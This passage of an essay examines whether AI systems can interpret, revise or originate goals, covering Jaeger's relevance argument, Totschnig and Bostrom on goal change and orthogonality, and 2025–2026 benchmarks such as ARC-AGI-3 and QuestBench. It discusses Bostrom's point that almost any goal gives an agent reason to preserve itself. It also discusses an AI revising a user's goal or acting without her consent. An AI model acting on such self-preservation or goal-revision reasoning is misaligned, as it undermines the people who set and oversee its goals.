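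In his essay *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated a wider problem with a story about three robots. The first robot's spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a bomb that will soon go off. The robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on it too. The designers then build a robot that works out the consequences of its actions before it moves. The bomb explodes just after this robot has proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant consequences to a list of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off.

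The logicians' solution doesn't help these robots much, because they still have to find the few facts that matter without examining all the others. This is the relevance problem. For example, if the garden sprinklers will wet the path, the neighbour's washing and a bag of cement, a robot has to identify the cement as important without first checking every paving stone.

### The argument from relevance

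In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue that every living thing solves this problem all the time and that no algorithm can fully do so. They distinguish small worlds from large ones, using terms from the statistician Leonard Savage. Everything in a small world, such as a game of chess, is well defined from the start, while in a large world clues are scarce, ambiguous or misleading and few problems are well defined. They call picking out what matters in a large world "relevance realization". It includes turning ill-defined problems into well-defined ones, so it covers much of what goal interpretation involves.

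Their argument has four main premises:

1. Nobody can list beforehand the features of a large world that might matter.
2. Heuristics, or rules of thumb for solving problems, presuppose that the relevant features have already been picked out, so an algorithm can't use heuristics to do the picking.
3. Organisms can pick out what is relevant because they have to keep themselves alive, which makes some things good for them and others bad.
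4. Algorithms have no such stake, because their goals come from outside.

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that relevance realization is not an algorithmic process. They accept that an algorithm can imitate it, but not that one can capture it completely.

### Whether a system needs a list

Jaeger and colleagues give several reasons why nobody can list all the features of a garden that could matter. These features are indefinite in number and perhaps infinite, since people can divide a garden into ever finer parts, and in many different ways. The features that matter in different situations have no defining property in common, just as no trait makes an animal fit for every environment. If a program searches for the relevant features, it first has to decide where to search, which is another problem of the same kind, and so on without end.

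Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, make a similar argument about new uses of objects. Psychologists call the actions that an object offers an agent its affordances. Renaudo, Zech and colleagues (2022), in *Computational models of affordance for robotics*, give the example of a coffee mug, which a person can drink from, a rodent can hide behind and an insect can land on. People also find new uses for objects, as when a gardener ties up tomatoes with old tights or hangs a CD in a cherry tree to frighten pigeons. Roli and his co-authors argue that nobody can list all such uses in advance or deduce new ones from those already known, and that an algorithm therefore can't discover them as an organism does.

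It is plausible that nobody can list everything that matters in a situation, but a system can learn to respond to features that nobody listed. No one has managed to define in words what makes a scribble a 5, yet programs that learned from examples have been reading handwritten numbers for decades. A language model also has no list of what matters in gardens, and whether it checks a bonfire heap for hedgehogs depends on what it learned from a great deal of text.

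Jaeger and colleagues answer that people still supply the frame for machine learning, if only indirectly. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, adds that all the correlations a language model finds were already in its data, however well hidden. People choose the data and the training objective, but in doing so they haven't decided what matters in this particular garden. A model might combine what it learned about council notices and seedlings, and fill the water butt before the ban begins, even if no text it had seen mentioned both.

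New uses of objects can also be found without a list. *Informational Resilience in the Human Cognitive Ecology* quotes Kauffman and Roli on how variation and natural selection exploit possible uses of things. This requires no deduction, because organisms vary and the variants that work survive. A program can also try variants and keep those that work, at least when each trial takes few resources. *Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance*, a review of robotics research, goes further and holds that the insight behind a new use must be computable from memories of objects and actions. The review proposes a design on that basis, which shows what some roboticists expect but not that a robot has done it.

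The general reply is that a system may be able to learn what nobody can formalise in advance. A defender of the argument could respond that a trained network is a formal rule, and that something in a large world will always fall outside it. Jaeger and colleagues compare their conclusion to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. The comparison is suggestive, but Gödel showed how to construct such a statement, while nobody has identified a feature of a garden that no program could learn to notice.

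### What rules of thumb take for granted

Jaeger and colleagues think that attempts to explain relevance by heuristics are circular. To choose a heuristic, an agent needs a definite goal, a set of possible actions and a way to tell which kind of situation it is in, so it must already know what is relevant. For example, a gardener might follow the rule of watering any plant that droops. But plants can droop because they are dry or waterlogged, or because grubs have eaten their roots, and the rule helps only if someone has recognised that the plant is dry.

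Their own account of bacteria suggests a way to break this circle. A bacterium swims towards nutrients and away from toxins without choosing a rule or being aware of a problem. It inherited the habit from ancestors that survived. An agent therefore doesn't need a reason for every choice of rule, because some of its responses can be dispositions it never chose. Training can give a machine such dispositions too.

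Jaeger and colleagues could object that evolution shaped the bacterium's habits to keep bacteria alive, while people train machines to serve human purposes. This difference is real, but it concerns whose purposes the habit serves and doesn't show that a trained machine can't recognise a waterlogged plant.

People often miss what is relevant too. A well-meaning neighbour may kill a cactus by overwatering it, for example. Jaeger and colleagues accept that all organisms are limited and that their choices need only be good enough. If people can interpret goals despite missing a lot, a machine doesn't need to capture relevance completely either. A defender could reply that the claim of incompleteness is about how organisms find what matters, not how often they succeed. But the argument then leaves open whether a machine could find what matters well enough by a different process.

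### Whether the stake has to be one's own

The premise about organisms rests on what biologists call autopoiesis, or self-manufacture. A living cell continually makes the parts that keep it going, and it dies if it stops. According to Jaeger and colleagues, staying alive is therefore every organism's first goal, and nobody gave it that goal. What is relevant to an organism then depends on its body and goals as well as its surroundings. For example, moving through water poses different problems for a paramecium and a porpoise. The paramecium, a microscopic single-celled organism, has to drill through water as if it were syrup, while the porpoise has to deal with the way water flows past its large body.

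On this view, a machine has nothing at stake. Jaeger argues that whatever an algorithm does, it does for someone else, who gave it its goal. Even if this is true, people also act on someone else's behalf when they interpret that person's goal. What matters in the garden depends on what the woman cares about. The system has to find out that she cares whether the rose lives, but it doesn't have to care itself. An executor can work out what a will requires without inheriting anything, and a vet can work out what is good for a cow.

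These examples don't quite settle the matter, because executors and vets are alive. A vet knows what pain is like and would lose clients if she ignored it. The examples show that a being with its own goals can act on what is at stake for another, but they leave open whether something without such goals could.

Jaeger and colleagues discuss a theory, which one of them helped develop, that gives the reply more support. It holds that an agent finds out what is relevant by dividing its effort among competing goals, making strategies compete, and shifting effort towards what works. They describe the theory as computational. They object that it takes the agent's goals for granted and may not apply to simpler organisms. Taking goals for granted is a serious gap if the aim is to explain where goals come from. In the garden, however, the woman supplies the goal, so a theory that takes goals as given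 may be enough.

A machine could acquire a stake in its own survival indirectly. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out that almost any goal that extends into the future gives an agent a reason to stay in existence so that it can keep pursuing the goal. A gardening system can't water anything without power, so it has a reason to notice the frayed cable by the pond. Jaeger and colleagues would call this an imposed motivation that imitates real motivation, which they think comes only from being able to perish, but it would still make the cable relevant to the system.

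The stronger claim, that no algorithm in the current framework is likely to have general intelligence, depends partly on Jaeger's definition of general intelligence, which takes seven characteristics from Roitblat: reasoning, problem solving, learning, common sense, autonomously defining and adjusting goals, dealing with ambiguity, and creating new representations of knowledge. A system without goals of its own fails this definition even if it successfully looks after many gardens. Jaeger predicts that if anyone ever creates a general AI, it will come out of a biological laboratory. Someone who thinks that general intelligence requires only the ability to interpret goals has no reason to accept this prediction unless interpretation also requires life.

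### What the performance of machines can show

Suppose the system moves the hedgehog, fills the water butt and asks about the rose before pruning it, and other systems do equally well in hundreds of gardens that nobody prepared them for. This would be good evidence against the premise that an algorithm depends on someone else to pick out the relevant features. Controlled experiments with hidden goals test current models in roughly this way. Repeated failure would give the premise only some support, because a system can also fail if it has a poor memory or wasn't given the information it needed.

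An algorithm's performance, good or bad, is not evidence about whether it has a stake of its own, since a system with no stake might garden perfectly and a living gardener might be hopeless. A score also could not show that a success was more than imitation, because Jaeger accepts that algorithms may outdo people at particular cognitive tasks and still regards this as mimicry. Whether the success is imitation matters to the woman in hospital only if the imitation breaks down. The argument is a reason to expect that it will break down somewhere, but it doesn't specify where.

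### Whether a rational agent could change its final goal

*Fully Autonomous AI* (Totschnig, 2020) starts from a disagreement between engineers and philosophers about what "autonomy" means. Engineers call a machine autonomous if it can carry out general instructions in concrete situations without human guidance, as a self-driving car does. This is close to goal interpretation. Philosophers, following Immanuel Kant, usually mean the ability to choose one's own goal or principle. Totschnig argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world could be autonomous in this sense too.

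He opposes what he calls the finality argument. According to this argument, a rational agent judges every action by its final goal, which it pursues as an end in itself. Replacing that goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it, so the agent will never choose to replace it. For example, an agent that wants only to grow roses won't take a pill that would make it want only to grow leeks, because there would then be fewer roses.

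One obvious objection to the finality argument is that people do change their deepest goals, as when a campaigner gives up politics for her family. Defenders of the argument reply that people are muddled products of evolution and never had a single final goal. To the objection that reconsidering a goal seems to be a mark of intelligence, they reply that this projects human habits onto machines. Totschnig finds both replies plausible enough to look for a better objection.

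Bostrom himself lists exceptions to the finality argument. An agent might change its final goals to gain others' trust, to satisfy others' preferences about its goals, or to become the kind of agent that has certain values. It might also simplify a complicated goal if storing part of it takes more resources than that part is ever likely to be worth. Bostrom also suggests that people may let their goals drift because they don't know exactly what their goals are.

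*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis, 2020), a computer scientist's commentary on Totschnig, adds that the finality argument assumes a perfect reasoner. An agent can avoid changing its goal only if it can foresee which actions would change it, and a perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality. Suppose the gardening system retrains itself on a course in horticulture, expecting to get better at growing roses, and afterwards favours vegetables. Its goal has changed, though it never chose to change it. Dennis also notes that a system short of time or memory may settle for an action that is good enough, or prefer a safe action to a risky one with a higher expected value. Such a system might sometimes change its goal deliberately.

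### Whether understanding changes what a goal means

Totschnig's own objection is that an agent's goals are not separate from its beliefs about the world, partly because it understands its goals in terms of those beliefs. He takes an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen, who was discussing Bostrom's scenario of a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. If the machine used up all the paper and all the people, the objects it went on making might no longer be paper clips. A machine that decided they weren't would have a reason to stop early.

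Petersen suggested that an exact technical description of the object might avoid the question. Totschnig disagrees because technical terms depend on theories. The metre, for example, is the distance that light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second, so its meaning depends on what physicists mean by light, vacuum and second. If a theory turns out to be wrong, a goal stated in its terms may need a new interpretation or have no meaning. Someone who inherited an eighteenth-century instruction to restore the vital force of the soil would have to decide whether to read it as its author did, which would make it impossible to carry out, or as he would have meant it if he had known what gardeners know now.

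This premise is convincing, but it doesn't show that the agent changes its goal. Suppose the woman told the system to keep the garden free of pests, and it later learns that half the insects it has been spraying eat the other half, so it stops spraying the predators. It now understands "pests" differently, but it still pursues the goal she gave it, and does so better than before. Defenders of the finality argument likewise say that the agent nominally keeps the same goal throughout.

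Totschnig answers that nobody can predict how an AI will come to understand the world, so an AI that reinterprets its goal is effectively deciding for itself what the goal will be. But an AI can be unpredictable without being autonomous. A patient who asks a doctor to make her better can't predict what he will prescribe, yet he hasn't replaced her goal with his own. Totschnig's worry is more serious if the machine's understanding becomes so strange that the person who set the goal can no longer judge whether the machine has kept to it. Bostrom, whom Totschnig quotes, also recognises that an AI might discover that its earlier ideas about values rested on confusion, and he regards how to ensure that it reinterprets them benignly as an open question.

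### Whether an intelligent agent would reject its goal

Totschnig thinks a further argument is decisive. A general intelligence would understand what goals are, including that a goal gets its authority from some value it is meant to serve, so it would adopt a goal only if the goal seemed valid in light of values it recognised. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the individual's will, but Totschnig expects a general AI to change its original goal whichever of these views is correct.

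This conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom, who formulated the thesis, uses "intelligence" to mean roughly the ability to predict, plan and find means to ends, so a machine could be extremely intelligent and have counting grains of sand as its only goal. He draws support from David Hume, who thought that a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume is right, a system might understand that counting sand serves no value and still continue to count.

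Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent's existing desires might be strong enough to override them, or a highly intelligent agent might never come to hold those beliefs. He also discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but points out that the man could still be an excellent planner.

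In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis. He claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not too complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. He includes these limits because he admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent that needs twenty years each time it checks what its goal is can't function.

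In one argument, Armstrong imagines an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. A less able AI with a strange goal, if connected to the oracle, could ask what each action would lead to and choose the best one for its goal. Together they would be a superintelligence with a strange goal. Armstrong also quotes a commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry.

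Totschnig can answer the chess computer example, because the computer understands only chess. He thinks people who imagine a superintelligence with a fixed goal are modelling it on today's narrow programs. The oracle is a harder case for him. He could say that the less able AI, if it were general, would also question its goal. But his argument assumes that a general intelligence treats a goal without a justifying value as moot, which requires more than understanding what a justification is. The woman may love roses, have no further reason for growing them, and recognize this without losing interest in them.

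Armstrong's theoretical argument for the orthogonality thesis doesn't explain how an intelligent agent would make a vague goal definite. He pairs an ideal agent with any measurable goal by rewarding the agent whenever it brings about the state of the world that the goal describes, and he sets aside the difficulties of measuring a goal. "Look after the garden" doesn't describe one state of the world, so someone has to interpret it before the reward can be set up. The thesis may well be true of goals that are already definite.

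Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, trace the conflict to two senses of "intelligence". Instrumental intelligence is the ability to find ways to reach a given goal, while general intelligence, as people have it, includes reflecting on goals. They think the orthogonality thesis is true of instrumental intelligence, but would need substantial new arguments to be credible for general intelligence. They conclude that the usual argument that a superintelligent AI could endanger humanity relies on both senses at once. Häggström (2021) defends that argument, but accepts that their reconstruction of it captures an important part of how many researchers think about the risk.

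Müller and Cannon point out that a person brought up to value only paper clips could reflect on that goal and give it up. They find it implausible that a general superintelligence would be unable to do the same, or would reflect and never revise anything. Human experience shows that a general intelligence can revise its goals, but not that every general intelligence must, since many thoughtful people examine what they have always wanted and still want it.

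Their distinction seems to imply that interpreting goals takes more than instrumental intelligence, since specifying an end requires some thought about what the end is for. But the system in the garden can reflect on the woman's goal without questioning its own. If its own goal is to do what she would accept, then working out what she wants from a garden is a means to that goal. Where she has no settled view, it can't discover one by prediction, and it may have to ask her or offer her a choice. That takes judgement about her concerns, but it doesn't require the system to doubt whether it should serve her.

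Dennis describes a similar arrangement, in which a system has a fixed final goal, such as serving humanity, and takes up and drops other goals below it. For example, when there are enough paper clips, the system switches to making something more useful. Its final goal never changes, but most people would probably say that it acts autonomously, and Dennis doubts that philosophers have good reason to disagree. Writing in 2020, before language models could act as agents, she also observed that programmers didn't yet understand how to build systems that adopt and drop goals flexibly enough, and she counted this among the main limits on AI.

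### Interpreting, revising and originating a goal

Cox's function β, which takes a state of the world and a goal and returns a goal, can represent all the cases these arguments discuss. The system interprets the woman's goal if it starts with "look after the garden" and arrives at "fill the water butt before the ban". It revises her goal if it starts with the same instruction and decides to turn her rose beds into a meadow because meadows feed more insects. It originates a goal if β receives no goal, as when a system that nobody has asked for anything starts studying moths.

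The notation doesn't distinguish interpreting from revising, because in both cases one goal goes in and another comes out. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) has the same difficulty. It describes systems that can revise their own objectives, and writes the process as

G_(t+1) = f(G_t, S_t, Δ_t, E_t)

Here G_t is the goal at time t, S_t is the state of the world as the system perceives it, Δ_t measures how far that state falls short of the goal, and E_t contains constraints such as rules and the user's preferences. The formula covers both the water butt and the meadow. To tell them apart, we have to ask whether the woman would accept the new goal as a reasonable version of what she asked for if she knew what the system knew.

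She might also welcome a change to her goal. The system could tell her that the lawn won't survive the ban and suggest clover, leaving her to decide whether to adopt the new goal. If it sowed the clover while she was under anaesthetic, it would have made that decision for her, even if she liked the result.

The argument from relevance is most persuasive when applied to originating goals. If Jaeger and colleagues are right about life, a machine can't have a goal that is fully its own. To conclude that it also can't interpret someone else's goal, they must assume that only a being with its own stake can tell what matters to another. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman combine the two abilities when they require a general AI to identify and refine its goals without human intervention. Identifying a goal without help is usually origination, and much of what people call refining a goal is interpretation.

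A thought experiment by Calderonio separates interpreting goals from originating them. A fully automatic car factory starts work only when a person presses a button. One day a part is missing, so the robots make a substitute from other parts and finish a car that differs from the blueprint. Calderonio argues that the robots didn't decide anything, because their program made them adaptable from the start, and that machines depend on people to start them and give them a purpose. But the robots still dealt with a problem that nobody had stated. If they could do this with a goal as general as the woman's, they would be interpreting goals without originating any.

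Totschnig's argument about meaning shows that a learning agent has to keep interpreting its goal, while his argument about validity concerns revising that goal. A system could therefore repeatedly change which insects it treats as pests without ever reconsidering whether it should look after the garden.

People do all three, which may be why it seems natural to require all three of a machine. Segerdahl (2022), a philosopher discussing Totschnig's article, asks whether giving future AI the right human self-image is a meaningful aim. Animals can have some of these abilities without the others. A cat pursues goals that nobody gave it, but it could not look after a garden for someone.

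## What controlled experiments show about hidden goals and incomplete instructions

Problems in running a garden or a school rarely have one right answer, so they make poor tests. Experimenters can instead build a small situation with a known right answer and withhold something from the system. They can hide the goal and see whether the system works it out, or delete part of a request and see whether the system notices the gap, asks about it, looks for the missing fact or guesses.

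The best-known experiment with a hidden goal is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that come without stated rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by François Chollet, released it in March 2026 and describes its design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

### A game without instructions

At each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and chooses one action. The available actions vary by game and can include five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody tells the player what the shapes are, what the keys do or what winning would look like. A language model gets the grid as text, along with the current level number. Its instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest only explains how to reply. "Win" is a very general goal here, because the player has to discover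 which state of the grid counts as winning.

An invented game shows how a player might work out an unstated goal. The player presses a key and a blue square moves left, so the square is probably the part the player controls. A grey bar at the edge also gets shorter. The bar might be a wall that the square wears down, or it might count the remaining moves. The player moves the square away from the bar and the bar shrinks again, so the wall idea looks wrong. One corner contains an empty outline the same size as the square. The player moves the square into it and the level ends. The next level has two squares that move in opposite directions, so getting into the outline needs a different plan.

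The designers allow only knowledge that people have without special training, such as that objects persist, one shape can be inside another, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals. They exclude words, numbers, pictures of keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". They also check that each game is new. Two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is no more than half as long as two separate programs combined.

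In any test of this kind, a player that presses keys at random will sometimes win without knowing the goal. The program that won the Foundation's trial competition in the summer of 2025, with a score of 12.58%, had learned to predict which actions would change the picture and tried as many of those as it could. For the final version, the designers aimed to keep random play from solving a level more than once in 10,000 attempts. They allow more lucky wins on the first level of each game, which serves as a tutorial. In one public game, random play wins that level once in 355 attempts.

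### Measuring a machine against people

Ten members of the public tried each game in a test centre in San Francisco, with no instructions and a soft limit of twenty minutes. The Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. Its claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that each game had some testers who solved it, and an ordinary person would not solve them all. OpenAI later estimated from the session records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

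The score for a level depends on the number of actions:

level score = (h ÷ a)²

Here a is the number of actions the model took, and h is the human baseline, the median number of actions among people who completed the level. The ratio h ÷ a is capped at 1.15 so that one lucky shortcut doesn't distort the result. With a baseline of 20, a model scores 100% if it takes 20 actions, 25% if it takes 40, and 4% if it takes 100. The Foundation stops a model at five times the baseline, so a level it hasn't completed by then scores zero.

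Later levels count for more because they combine what the player should have learned earlier. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15. A player that completes the first three at human efficiency and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15 = 40%. If it needed twice as many actions as people on those levels, it would score 10%.

Only actions count toward the score, so a model can reason at length before each move without penalty. The score measures how much experience a player needs before it can act well. Needing less experience also matters outside games, where gaining it can do harm. For example, an assistant might learn what a folder is for only by deleting it and waiting for complaints.

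### Scores from March to September 2026

At release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 at 0.10%. Semafor reported at the time that Chollet expected any rapid improvement in these scores to represent real progress towards AGI.

Scores improved within months. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% the same month. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, also gives 30.16% as Claude Opus 5's official score. In September, OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one built on features that OpenAI provides, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. All of these results come from the 55 semi-private games, which the Foundation keeps for testing commercial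 models. Scores run higher on the 25 public games, which are easier.

| System | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | Semi-private | Standard | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Semi-private | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Semi-private | Standard | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Semi-private | OpenAI's context features | 99.9% |
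| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Public | OpenAI's context features | 38.3% |
| Average human tester (OpenAI's estimate) | Public | None | 48% |

Not every leading model has an official score. When Astra came out, Willison noted that Claude Fable 5, its closest competitor, had no published result.

### What the harness changes

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled the company's researchers because the model had completed the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. Sol produces private reasoning before it chooses a move. The Foundation's harness discarded that reasoning after every move but kept the moves and brief notes, so Sol could see what it had done but rarely why. When the history grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

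OpenAI turned on two settings from its own products. One keeps the reasoning from earlier moves, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. Neither setting gives hints about the games, but Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. A good part of Sol's failure therefore came from losing earlier reasoning and history, and its official score understated its ability to infer goals.

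OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize found the same effect in its own tests of Astra. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's context features even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". That is 34 points above its best result on the standard harness, where its reasoning effort was set to the maximum. Remembering what it had already worked out helped Astra more than extra reasoning before each move.

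ARC Prize now publishes both figures because the standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, while the other harness measures what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage did too. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

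Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the harsher criticism that Astra's record scores rely on heavily optimised prompts instead of general intelligence. This doesn't fit ARC Prize's account, in which the adapter preserves reasoning and summarises long histories, and it doesn't explain the 62.7% that Astra reached without the adapter. The complaint that rival developers can't use OpenAI's harness is fairer, and a good reason to compare companies on the standard harness.

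Some harnesses do part of the reasoning for the model. Before the release, the Foundation hired researchers to write harnesses for three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on games the researchers hadn't seen. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The Foundation concluded that a score achieved with such a harness partly measures the ingenuity of the people who wrote it, and that this ingenuity doesn't carry over to new games.

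The same doubt applies to the near-perfect scores that several groups have reported for themselves. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness that has a model write a program for how each game works, test it against everything seen so far, and plan with it. They report about 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. When a model scored below 80 on a game, they reran the game with a stronger model or setting and kept the better score, which raises the average. Strands Agents reports 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own harness. ARC Prize doesn't count public scores, and to show why, it released a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves.

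The method of Zeng and colleagues is still interesting because its advice is for investigating any game. They tell the model to decide what the objects are, guess the rule and check the guess. Models that do much better with this advice already had the separate abilities but didn't reliably combine them unprompted.

### What success at a hidden goal shows

Astra's notes suggest that it did more than search. ARC Prize found that it devised a shorthand for each game to record where the objects were, which click controlled which part, and what it planned to do next. In a separate trial, where it could also run code, Astra played a maze game with guards. It began with a program to find routes, then added rules for combat, a program to model the moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what it saw.

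Astra also needed little experience. With maximum effort and OpenAI's context features, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that a leading model tends to play about as efficiently as a person once it understands how a game works. ARC Prize had expected machines to need far more exploration than people, even when they succeeded.

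This is strong evidence that a current system can find out what counts as success without being told. That was still in serious doubt in March, and the scores below 1% are no longer the state of the art.

It is harder to say how much of the success comes from goal inference. The Foundation lists four abilities that the games require: exploring, building a model of how things work, setting a goal, and planning. A player scores zero whether it heads for the wrong corner or picks the right one but can't reach it. Success can also come about in different ways. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026), a paper on how to recognise adaptive reasoning, points out that in the earlier ARC tests a solver could reach the same correct answer by inferring a rule, searching through candidate programs, or sampling many guesses and ranking them. In ARC-AGI-3, a player could end the first level by accident,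 see the level number change, and learn from that what winning looks like.

An experimenter could separate the abilities by telling half of the players the goal and leaving the other half to find it. If a model scored 90% when told the goal and 60% when not, the difference would roughly measure how much having to infer the goal lowered its score. The published scores don't include this comparison.

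Practice may also explain part of the rise. The Foundation believes that companies' models had, by design or not, trained on material very like the earlier ARC puzzles. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the puzzles' code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta) in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 deliberately differ from the public ones, which makes such practice harder. But a developer could still train a model on thousands of invented games of the same general type, and a high score would then be weaker evidence of how the model copes with something unfamiliar. A rapid rise would mean real progress, as Chollet expects, only to the extent that it didn't come from such training, and nobody outside the companies can check that.

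The most important limit of these games as a test of goal interpretation is that somebody fixed the goal in advance. ARC Prize itself says that the games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals" and lack the open-endedness of the real world. Jaeger and colleagues would call such a game a small world, even though it is unfamiliar to the player at first. They could accept all of Astra's scores and still maintain that algorithms can't find what matters in a large world.

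In the games, the player also learns when a guess is correct, because the level ends when the player reaches the winning state. The man whose mother has been falling gets no such signal when he decides that the real problem is the telephone. He may not know for months whether he was right, and if the calls stop, he won't be sure whether he was the reason.

### Requests with something missing

People usually give some instruction, so incomplete requests are a more common problem than goals that nobody has mentioned. The typical experiment starts with a complete request, removes part of it, and compares the results. The main experiments of this kind date from 2025 and tested models that companies have since replaced several times. Their designs are still useful, but their scores don't describe the systems of late 2026.

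OpenAI's GDPval, published in the autumn of 2025, consists of tasks that experienced professionals in 44 occupations drew from their own jobs, such as producing a legal brief or an engineering drawing. Other professionals in the same occupation compare a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. The standard prompts explain each task at length and come with the files attached. OpenAI recognised that employees often have to find out what the task is, which these prompts don't test, and rewrote 220 of them at less than half their original length. The short versions left out where to find certain data in the files, how to approach the problem and what format the result should have.

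GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, did worse with the short prompts, and the researchers attributed this to its trouble working out the missing context. GDPval gives a model one attempt and no conversation, so GPT-5 could only search the files or guess. A model can find the right column of a spreadsheet by searching, but a client's wish for two pages instead of ten may not be written down anywhere.

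*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests only how well a model chooses a question. Each problem lacks exactly one fact, and the model has to pick, from a list, the question that would supply it. In a simple invented example, a family buys n theatre tickets at £12 each and one programme at £5. The total is 12n + 5, so the model should ask "How many tickets?" rather than "How long is the play?" The harder problems involve chains of logical rules, or a plan for stacking blocks when the position of one block is unknown. To find the right question in these, the model has to work backwards from the conclusion and identify the missing fact that every route to it depends on.

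The best models of that time did well on the arithmetic problems but chose the right question in only about 40 to 50% of the logic and planning problems. They sometimes chose the wrong question for a problem they could solve when nothing was missing. In the planning problems, they also tended not to choose "not sure", even when it was an option. Solving a problem and seeing what is missing from it therefore seem to be partly separate abilities, as Funke suspected they are in people. QuestBench doesn't test whether a question is worth the other person's time, because one question is always enough to make the problem solvable.

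Programmers face the same difficulty with bug reports. *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya et al., 2025) used a language model to shorten real bug reports until important details were gone. Coding agents then worked from the full report, the short report alone, or the short report plus a simulated user who knew the full report and would answer questions. Comparing the results helps distinguish failures caused by missing information from those caused by a lack of ability.

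By default the agents rarely asked questions and treated the short report as if it were complete. Even when the researchers encouraged them to ask, they had trouble telling a complete report from an incomplete one. When they did talk to the user, they usually got the information they needed, and in the best case this improved their results by 74% over working alone. With that improvement, an agent that repaired 20 of 100 faults alone would repair about 35. The agents were worse at recognising that they needed to ask than at using the answer. The models tested, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024.

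Users often reveal what they want piece by piece, and sometimes they learn it themselves only by seeing the options. UserBench (Qian et al., 2025) imitates this with travel planning. A simulated user starts with a vague request and reveals her preferences gradually and indirectly. She might mention an early meeting, for example, and leave the assistant to conclude that she needs to arrive the evening before. The assistant can search for flights, hotels and so on, and can keep asking questions. On average, the models' answers matched everything the user wanted in only about 20% of cases, and even the best models drew out fewer than 30% of her preferences by asking. The models could search well enough, but they mostly gave up too early on finding out what she wanted.

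In all three studies, models from 2024 and 2025 tended to carry on when they should have stopped to ask. This may no longer be true. The same companies' models went from below 1% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in about six months, and a habit of not asking may be easier to train away than an inability to infer a rule. Some weak evidence about current models comes from a customer testimonial in OpenAI's own announcement. Live Science quotes Niko Grupen of the legal software company Harvey, who said there that Astra "surfaces unsupported assumptions" in legal work and turns gaps into concrete drafting positions. A lawyer would be glad to hear about a gap, but would want to decide for herself what position to take.

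The simulated users are a weakness in all such experiments. They know the full report or the complete list of preferences, reply at once, and answer correctly. A real user reporting a software fault may not know which version she is running, may take days to reply, and may be annoyed by the third question. An agent that learned from simulated users to ask questions freely could easily ask real users too many, because the burden of extra questions adds up quickly.

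### When more than one problem would be right

Each of these experiments has an answer that somebody settled before the test began.

| Experiment | What the system lacks | How it can find out | What counts as right |
|---|---|---|---|
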